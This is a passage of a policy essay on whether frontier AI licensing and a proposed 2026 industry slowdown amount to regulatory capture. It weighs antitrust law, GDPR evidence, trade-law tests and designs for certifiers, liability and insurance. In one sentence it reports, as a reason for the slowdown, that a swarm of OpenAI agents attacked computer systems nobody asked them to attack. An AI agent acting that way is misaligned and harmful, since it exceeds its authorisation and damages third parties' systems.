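Altman tried to answer the charge of regulatory capture in May 2023, writing that "regulatory capture is bad, and we shouldn't mess with models below the threshold". Amodei replied to Sacks that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them "makes no sense for us". Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly called for lighter rules for smaller companies that are not at the frontier. This fits his argument about customers, but it is easier for Anthropic to support lighter rules for companies that buy from it than for companies that might replace it.

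Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who resigned from Google in 2023, replied to Ng: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat". His resignation is good evidence that fear of AI is not simply a commercial invention, but it has no bearing on whether a particular licence would be well designed.

Critics of licensing have financial interests too. Meta published open-weight models while LeCun worked there, and Ng and Sacks invest in start-ups. Dismissing arguments because the people making them have a financial interest would rule out most of the case against licensing as well as most of the case for it.

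### The slowdown of September 2026

By 2026 the dispute had spread from licences to the pace of development. Amodei called for mandatory testing in a June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to "lock in its own dominance". In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI research if necessary. They wrote that competition discouraged any company from slowing down alone.

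Amodei published his slowdown plan on 12 September. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. Under the plan, companies in democratic countries would admit evaluators, then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX's AI business, responded favourably the same day.

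Competitors that agree to improve their products more slowly risk breaking the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

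On 18 September four subscribers sued the companies, alleging that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. Their complaint relies on public statements and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also accept that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. American antitrust law generally protects such requests, even from companies hoping to weaken their competitors.

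Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel", and said METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The conservative commentator Erick Erickson quotes both remarks in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). Erickson adds that audits are a fixed cost that start-ups cannot afford, and that Amodei's essay does not mention making companies pay for harm their products cause. He also argues that under an approval process based on model size, Anthropic "clears the threshold and startups do not". But a company below a compute threshold needs no approval, so the barrier would affect start-ups trying to grow past it.

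Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies seeking both safety rules and antitrust exemptions. In October the administration dismissed the request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. But some senators had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

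### Would a slowdown pay?

A joint slowdown could be profitable even if it excluded no competitors. Suppose four laboratories each spend $10 billion a year on training, mostly to keep up with one another. If all four cut this by a fifth and kept their customers, each would save $2 billion a year. A laboratory that made the cut alone might lose customers to a better model. Economists would expect a cartel to solve this problem, but companies that sincerely feared an unsafe race would face it too.

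The saving would not last if other developers kept going. Erickson says open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so if only the leaders halted for six months, they could lose their lead. Even a partial slowdown would narrow it, so leaders acting for profit would want the limits to apply to their followers too. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Critics can read this as a plan to preserve Anthropic's lead, but it can also mean that careful companies should not lose customers to reckless ones.

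In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should police itself. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a "ruse".

Most antitrust specialists who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in official guidance. One warned of a long history of "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another cited a 1978 case in which a professional society had banned engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected this defence. A third contributor preferred government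 regulation, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public.

These objections apply more strongly to a private agreement than to a licence. Companies that set a speed limit together can choose one that suits them, and outsiders have no right to see the reasons. Legislators can also set a bad limit at the companies' request, but they must do it in a public statute that courts can review.

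Competition may itself reduce some risks, as the EU's antitrust chief has said, according to a Law360 headline (*EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). This is plausible for faults that customers notice, since they can switch to a safer product. It is less convincing for dangers to other people, which customers may not see or pay to avoid.

### What a motive can show

If a company would profit from a safety rule, its evidence deserves extra scrutiny, but the danger may still be real. For example, Reckitt had a commercial reason to withdraw its Suboxone tablets, but children were swallowing them.

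The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 1 percent chance that an untested model will cause $100 billion of damage, and that a $5 million test would halve this chance. The test prevents $500 million of expected damage, so it is still worth having if it also brings Anthropic $50 million in extra profit. That profit may be a reason to doubt the 1 percent estimate if it came from Anthropic, but not if it came from an independent researcher.

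The specific rules a company supports are better evidence of its motives than its support for regulation in general. California's law, which Anthropic endorsed, imposes its full duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A company seeking to burden start-ups would have preferred a law without that exemption. Support for tests that open-weight models could not pass for technical reasons, even when they were no more dangerous than closed models, would be much stronger evidence of a protectionist aim.

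Erickson also notes that some Anthropic investors fund groups that campaign for AI safety. This creates a conflict of interest, but two of the investors he names, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, were funding work on AI risk before Anthropic existed. Their concern may have led them to invest in the company.

### Europe's data protection law

No country has run a licensing system for frontier AI long enough to measure its effect on competition. The closest case with good data is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It limits how companies can use personal data and imposes fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover.

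*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. It found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and that launches of new apps fell by half. The fall in launches is more worrying than the exits, because some of the missing apps would have become popular and nobody could have known in advance which ones. The exits alone might not have mattered much, since app stores contain many products that hardly anyone uses.

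*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studies how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected companies that supply websites with tools such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the short run after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, websites reduced their use of these suppliers by 15 percent, and a measure of market concentration rose by 17 percent. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so Google and Facebook gained share. By the end of 2018, however, websites were using as many suppliers as before the GDPR.

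These studies show that a rule aimed largely at the power of big technology companies can hurt small ones more, but they are a poor guide to how large the effect would be for AI. One person can write an app in a few weeks, so even a modest legal cost may exceed what the app will ever earn. The GDPR applied to companies of all sizes, whereas a frontier licence would exempt most developers. The GDPR also restricted the data that many apps relied on for advertising revenue, so some of the exits were due to lost income rather than the cost of compliance. Neither study measured what people gained in privacy.

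The GDPR is more relevant to developers near a low threshold, such as Europe's, and to start-ups that adapt someone else's model. CSIS notes that California and New York put duties only on model developers. A start-up that only uses a model in its product would not have these duties, but one that retrains the model heavily might count as a developer.

### How frontier AI differs from guns and drugs

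A company that wants to match the leading AI laboratories needs at least hundreds of millions of dollars, so a $5 million licence would rarely change its decision to enter. Gunmaking was easier to enter, and new companies were making cheap pistols within months of the 1968 import ban. But losing even one AI company could matter more than losing a small gunmaker, because fewer companies compete at the frontier. In the earlier worked example, going from nine firms to eight raises the price by less than 1, whereas going from four to three raises it by 4.

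AI also differs in who bears the risk. A dangerous medicine mainly harms the people who take it, and a gun mainly harms the people within range. A model that helped someone release a virus could harm people everywhere, including many who had never used AI. The damage could exceed everything the developer owned, so the threat of lawsuits, which Erickson prefers to audits, would deter too little. This strengthens the case for acting before release, but the benefit would be hard to measure, because most studies of a licence that prevented one catastrophe in fifty years would find only its costs.

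Finally, no accepted test shows that a frontier model is safe. The FDA can compare how much of a generic drug reaches the blood with how much of the original does, and outsiders can tell when it demands more evidence than it needs. An AI regulator would have to choose a standard before anyone knew how well it predicted harm. The leading laboratories have the most experience of testing such models, so officials would probably ask them for help. Even if the laboratories gave honest advice, they would tend to recommend methods they already used. A newcomer with a different kind of model could then fail a test that was a poor measure of its safety.

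## Testing a safety rule for protectionism and designing licences against it

An AI regulator that adopted the leading laboratories' tests could unintentionally reject a safe newcomer. Trade officials face a similar problem, because a product standard can protect consumers and shut out foreign competitors at the same time. International trade law has a method for judging such standards, and most of it also suits domestic licences.

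### The clove cigarette dispute

The World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* governs its members' compulsory product rules. A government may protect health and safety at whatever level it considers appropriate. But it must treat imports no less favourably than "like products" made at home, and its rules may not be "more trade-restrictive than necessary" for their purpose. It must also drop a rule once the reason for it has gone, or once a less restrictive rule would be enough.

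Indonesia used the agreement to challenge a 2009 American law. To discourage young smokers, Congress had banned cigarettes flavoured with cloves, fruit or candy, but it exempted menthol. Clove cigarettes had 0.1 percent of the US market and came mostly from Indonesia. A quarter of American smokers used menthols, and American companies made most of those, according to *Cigarettes and Public Health at the WTO*, an article from the American Society of International Law.

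The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in April 2012 that the US ban on clove cigarettes discriminated against Indonesia. The Congressional Research Service's *The Tobacco Control Act's Ban of Clove Cigarettes and the WTO* explains the reasoning. Products are alike if they compete with each other, and a government needs a legitimate regulatory reason to treat them differently. Congress had banned flavours because they hide the harshness of smoke, but it exempted menthol, which does the same. The United States replied that banning menthol would create a black market and overwhelm the health system with addicted smokers. The Appellate Body doubted this because those smokers could still buy ordinary cigarettes.

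Indonesia's other main argument was that the ban was stricter than necessary. A lower panel rejected it because Indonesia had not shown that a milder rule would reduce youth smoking as much, and Indonesia did not appeal. The ban therefore discriminated even though it served a sound purpose. Congress could have ended the discrimination by banning menthol as well, just as it could make the sporting test fair by applying it to American guns.

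The panel's decision also shows that the burden of proof matters a great deal. A national government could not show that a milder rule would work, and a start-up challenging an AI licence would probably do worse, because the regulator and the leading laboratories would hold most of the test results. A domestic version of the necessity test should therefore make the regulator explain why it rejected milder rules.

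### Five questions

The trade agreement protects foreign producers, so it does nothing for an American start-up facing American incumbents. The following questions adapt it to both:

1. Does the rule treat like products alike, whoever makes them?
2. Is the risk documented? Injuries are the best evidence, but for a new danger, experiments may have to do.
3. Would a less restrictive rule do as well?
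4. Can incumbents decide whether a rival qualifies, for example by sitting on the licensing board or by withholding something the rival needs?
5. Did harm fall, or only entry?

The questions about equal treatment, risk and milder rules come from the agreement. The question about harm extends the agreement's requirement to drop rules once the reason for them is gone. The question about incumbents comes from the disputes over drug samples.

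| Rule | Like products alike? | Risk documented? | Milder rule as good? | Incumbents decide? | Did harm fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sporting test for imported guns | No | Partly | Probably | No | Unclear; American pistols filled much of the gap |
| Gun dealer licences, 1993–94 | Mostly | Weakly, for home dealers | Probably, targeted inspections | No | Unclear; entry fell sharply |
| Machine-gun ban of 1986 | No, older guns exempt | Partly | Unclear | No | Probably little at first |
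| Drug approval since 1962 | Yes | Yes | For some products | No | Probably, but so did the number of new drugs |
| Removal of unapproved colchicine | No, first to qualify won exclusivity | Yes | Probably, a grace period | No | Not measured; the price soared |
| Restricted drugs before the CREATES Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, supervised sale of samples | Yes | No sign that refusing samples helped |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes, above a size limit | Partly | Hard to think of one | No | Too early to say |

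A bad answer to the question about incumbents is the hardest to excuse, because safety rarely requires a competitor rather than an official to make the decision. A bad answer to the question about milder rules is a reason to narrow the rule rather than repeal it. The answers alone don't prove capture, which also requires evidence that the industry brought about the rule.

The column on harm has the fewest clear answers, partly because nobody arranged to measure harm before the rule took effect. A legislature could require the regulator to record incidents and the number of new firms for a year or two beforehand.

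### Criteria, deadlines and appeals

A legislature can limit favouritism by publishing the requirements for a licence and obliging the regulator to license everyone who meets them. The federal gun dealer licence worked this way before 1993, but almost anyone could meet its requirements. Requirements can also be too narrow if they describe how incumbents already work. The trade agreement requires governments to specify performance rather than design wherever appropriate. An AI rule of that kind would limit how often a model could give useful help with making a nerve agent, and let the developer choose the safeguards.

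California has moved towards published criteria for the private bodies that check AI systems. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the first version of a bill on these bodies asked the attorney general to judge whether an applicant's plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk". That version also required independence from the AI industry without saying how much. Governor Newsom signed a very different version in September 2026. Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish its criteria by the start of 2028, but is not expressly obliged to approve every applicant that meets them.

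Deadlines stop a regulator from refusing an application by ignoring it. The trade agreement requires governments to publish normal processing times or give applicants an estimate, to tell them promptly what is missing from an application, and to explain delays. American drug law before 1962 went further, letting a company start selling if the FDA missed its deadline. Automatic approval would be risky for an open-weight AI model, and Carpenter's study of the FDA suggests that deadlines can rush reviewers even without it. The law could instead require a regulator that misses a deadline to give written reasons, and allow the applicant to go to court.

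Courts also protect companies from the government. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, warns that a powerful AI regulator could retaliate against laboratories that fall out of political favour, and recommends judicial review of its main decisions. But if competitors can also appeal against a licence, some will do so to cause delay, much as brand-name drug companies used petitions against generics. A law could let competitors submit evidence without letting them delay the decision.

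### Fees and thresholds

Governments can charge small companies lower fees, as the FDA does for drug applications and Oregon proposed to do for gun dealers. But fees are usually a small part of the total cost. If getting an AI model approved costs $5 million, including a $500,000 regulator's fee, a start-up with a fee waiver still has to pay 90 percent of the total. Mehta suggests other help for small developers, including grants, free compliance software and supervised trials under lighter rules.

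A computing threshold for AI licences needs updating as computing gets cheaper, but each update gives lobbyists a chance to influence it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list some of the questions a regulator would have to settle, such as whether the computation used to generate training data counts, and whether repeated work counts twice when a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point. Each answer would move some models above or below the threshold, and the companies with the most to gain would also have the most technical knowledge to support their arguments.

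Mehta proposes a more flexible score for the systems that laboratories use internally:

score = training computation × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the score of the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. Suppose a start-up's model took 10²⁶ operations to train and scores 0.5 for autonomy and 0.02 for reach. Multiplying the three figures gives 10²⁴, a hundredth of the result for a model that took as many operations to train but scores 1 on both scales. The start-up would therefore need fewer safeguards.

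However, the score can fall when the danger has not. If the industry leader doubled its reach, the start-up's reach score would drop to 0.01 and its total score would halve, although its model had not changed. A model with few users can also be very dangerous if one of them wants to build a weapon. Mehta would set a minimum reach score for highly capable models, which helps only if the minimum is high enough.

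### Access, expiry and outside opinions

The CREATES Act gave generic drug makers a way to get the samples they needed. AI start-ups seldom need a competitor's model to test their own, but they need qualified testers who are available. The trade agreement forbids governments from putting foreign applicants behind domestic ones in the queue. An AI law could similarly require licensed testers to take applicants in order. It would probably also need to limit how many places in the queue one company could hold, since the leading laboratories release the most models.

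Testers need access to the developer. The Illinois law gives auditors all the materials they reasonably need. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that evaluators should have access to a developer's unredacted risk report and most capable models, and be largely free to publish their criticisms (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026). A right of access can still fail if the developer responds slowly or chooses an evaluator that asks easy questions.

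An expiry date makes the supporters of a rule defend it again. The first version of California's bill would have ended each certifier's authority after three years unless it reapplied. Mehta recommends requiring Congress to renew an AI regulator's powers periodically, so that a later government does not inherit them automatically. But each renewal also gives industry a chance to bargain, as drug companies do over the FDA's fees. Opponents can also end a useful rule by preventing a vote on its renewal.

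Requiring officials to review a rule is safer than letting it expire automatically, but the duty is easier to neglect. To spare officials from constant reviews, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection changed a requirement to review AI standards "at least annually" to "regularly", which left no deadline to enforce.

A competition authority can give an opinion on a new licence before it takes effect, as the US Federal Trade Commission has long done by commenting on state licensing bills. An authority can also act afterwards when incumbents control a licensing board. In North Carolina, a board of mostly practising dentists told people without dental licences to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board was not immune from antitrust law because the state had not actively supervised it. Opinions are weaker than lawsuits because legislators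 can ignore them. A competition authority also has no special knowledge of whether an AI model is dangerous, so it is better at identifying who a licence would exclude than at judging whether the exclusion is worthwhile.

### Who pays for the tests

If developers pay their own testers, a tester that wants more work has a reason to be lenient. California's new law lets an approved verification body charge the company it assesses, but only at reasonable market rates and never on terms that depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but a developer can still hire a different tester the next year.

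Anthropic has suggested paying testers with government money or from a pooled fund, so that their income would not depend on a particular client. A pool that only the leading laboratories paid into might still favour their methods. Public money avoids that problem but depends on Congress. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which never received enough money to enforce export controls on AI chips properly, even though both parties supported them. Delays at an underfunded test laboratory would affect every developer but harm start-ups most.

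### Regulating the company

The main alternatives to licensing each AI model differ in who could most easily capture them. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers as companies, much as governments regulate banks. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

Their case rests partly on how AI has changed. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics because it had learned to reason at length before answering. It would almost certainly have fallen below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Some risks, such as a spy stealing a new training method, are not tied to a particular model. And when a developer updates its products constantly, a regulator can ask it to report its discoveries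 and precautions at regular intervals, without having to decide which update counts as a new model.

Companies might try to avoid the rule by splitting their spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms.

A spending trigger this high would do little to keep anyone out, because the companies it covered could easily afford to comply and smaller developers would be exempt. Capture would be more likely to weaken the rules than to block competitors, because one agency would deal year after year with five to ten companies that employ most of the experts it needs. Incumbents that wanted protection would have to ask for a lower trigger. That request would deserve suspicion, although people worried about dangerous small developers might also make it.

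### Competing private certifiers

Ball proposes a market in regulation. A government commission would license several private certifiers, which would set their own safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose a certifier or stay out. Those that joined could not be sued for harm that other people caused by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

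Ball argues for private certifiers because a single government regulator would be easier to capture. It would attract pressure from AI companies and from lawyers, doctors, teachers and others whose work AI threatens. These professions might, for example, seek a rule that a licensed professional must review an AI system's advice. With several certifiers, no group could get what it wanted by winning over one agency.

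Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. To deter this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove legal protection from all its clients. Careful companies would then avoid careless certifiers. The threat works best when no certifier is large, because revoking the licence of one that served most of the industry would expose all those clients to lawsuits at once, and the commission might not dare to do it.

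Certifiers could also shape the law to suit themselves. Fathom, an organisation that promotes this model, sponsored California's bill while hoping to become a certifier. It told legislators that probably only a handful of organisations would qualify, including itself. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal, which drew heavily on earlier work by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. These connections are a reason to examine who could meet the entry requirements for certifiers, though they do not make the idea wrong.

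The California Senate Judiciary Committee found several faults in the 2025 bill. Certifiers would have audited their own independence, and the attorney general could not have changed their plans. Certification would also have protected companies from almost any claim except one for intentional misconduct. For example, if a company noticed serious faults in the certified software of its self-driving cars but put them on the road anyway, and one killed a pedestrian, the family could not have sued the company.

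The final law has no such protection. Certification is voluntary, and in court an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This removes the worst incentive to find a lenient certifier, but it also removes the main reason Ball gave for developers to join. Developers may still want a certificate to reassure customers. Working groups that advise the state must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. This makes it harder for one company to write the standards, but not for several companies with a shared interest to do so.

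Other states have been cautious too. Fathom (2026) reports that Virginia ordered a study of the model and that Connecticut passed a voluntary pilot programme. California's scheme has not started yet, so there is no evidence on whether competition between certifiers raises or lowers their standards.

### Liability and insurance

Liability leaves companies free to enter the market and makes them pay if their carelessness hurts someone. The California Senate Judiciary Committee argued that liability gives developers a reason to keep looking for dangers after release, while a certified company only has to satisfy its certifier. Courts can take a good certificate into account without treating it as a complete defence.

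Ball accepts that developers should be liable for what their own systems do, but not for what customers do with them. Telephone companies do not compensate victims of phone fraud, and he thinks AI will become just as basic to the economy. He also expects victims to sue whichever company has the most money. A Chinese start-up built its AI agent, Manus, partly on an Anthropic model, so anyone the agent harmed would have found Anthropic the easiest company to sue, whoever was to blame. Because a developer can always control a closed model better than an open-weight one, a court could find almost any open-weight release careless.

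Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half the money from American injury cases, compared with 85 percent under a federal vaccine-injury scheme.

Compulsory insurance would help cover damage that exceeds what a company owns, up to the policy's limit, but it could also make entry harder. Suppose the law required $1 billion of cover, and an insurer put the yearly chance of a full claim at 0.2 percent for an established laboratory and 1 percent for an unknown one. Before the insurer's costs and profit, the premiums would be $2 million and $10 million. Like Carpenter's cautious regulator, the insurer would put newcomers at a disadvantage because it knew less about them. It might also require every client to copy the leading laboratories' methods.

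The most direct way to capture a liability system is to get an exemption from the legislature, as American gunmakers did in 2005. Ball's safe harbour would give AI developers part of the same protection in return for audits, which the gunmakers never had to accept.

### Disclosure alone

Disclosure laws cost newcomers the least and give officials no power to favour one company's model over another's. But they are easy to weaken, because developers write the documents themselves and can keep them vague. Outside audits would make that harder, but California had not passed a law requiring them for AI by July 2026, despite several attempts.

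Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association, had opposed a bill to register AI auditors, arguing in a letter that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and lacked standards. A register would have supplied part of what was missing, though the groups may have thought it fell short. TechNet then opposed the bill to set criteria for verification bodies, saying that companies needed national or international standards instead of a different set in each state. Newsom signed both bills on the same day, CIO Dive reports. If the groups still oppose compulsory audits once California has a working register and published criteria, their earlier objection will look more like a way to avoid being audited.

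### The dangerous small developer

Many of these designs protect competition by exempting small developers, some of which may be dangerous. A company with 30 employees could spend a few million dollars adapting an open-weight model to design viruses. Its spending would be far below $1 billion, and its revenue would be below the $500 million limit in state law.

The gap will probably widen. Ball estimated in 2025 that an AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, a capability that requires a $1 billion project today would cost $10 million in two years. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that rules for the largest companies would then not be enough, and say of the remaining risk, "we do not have any very good answer".

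A partial answer is to exempt small developers from most duties but still require them to run a narrow test for the worst dangers. Something visible in advance, such as training a model on data about dangerous pathogens, should trigger this requirement. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if it applied only after a developer had discovered a dangerous ability, developers would have a reason not to look for one.

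A government laboratory could run the test for free. Testing 200 small models a year at $100,000 each would cost the public $20 million, whereas full approval for all of them, at $5 million each, would cost their developers $1 billion. Only models that failed the test would need full approval. The test would still miss developers who hid their work or released it from abroad. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if dangerous abilities spread that widely, society should also invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure from attack.
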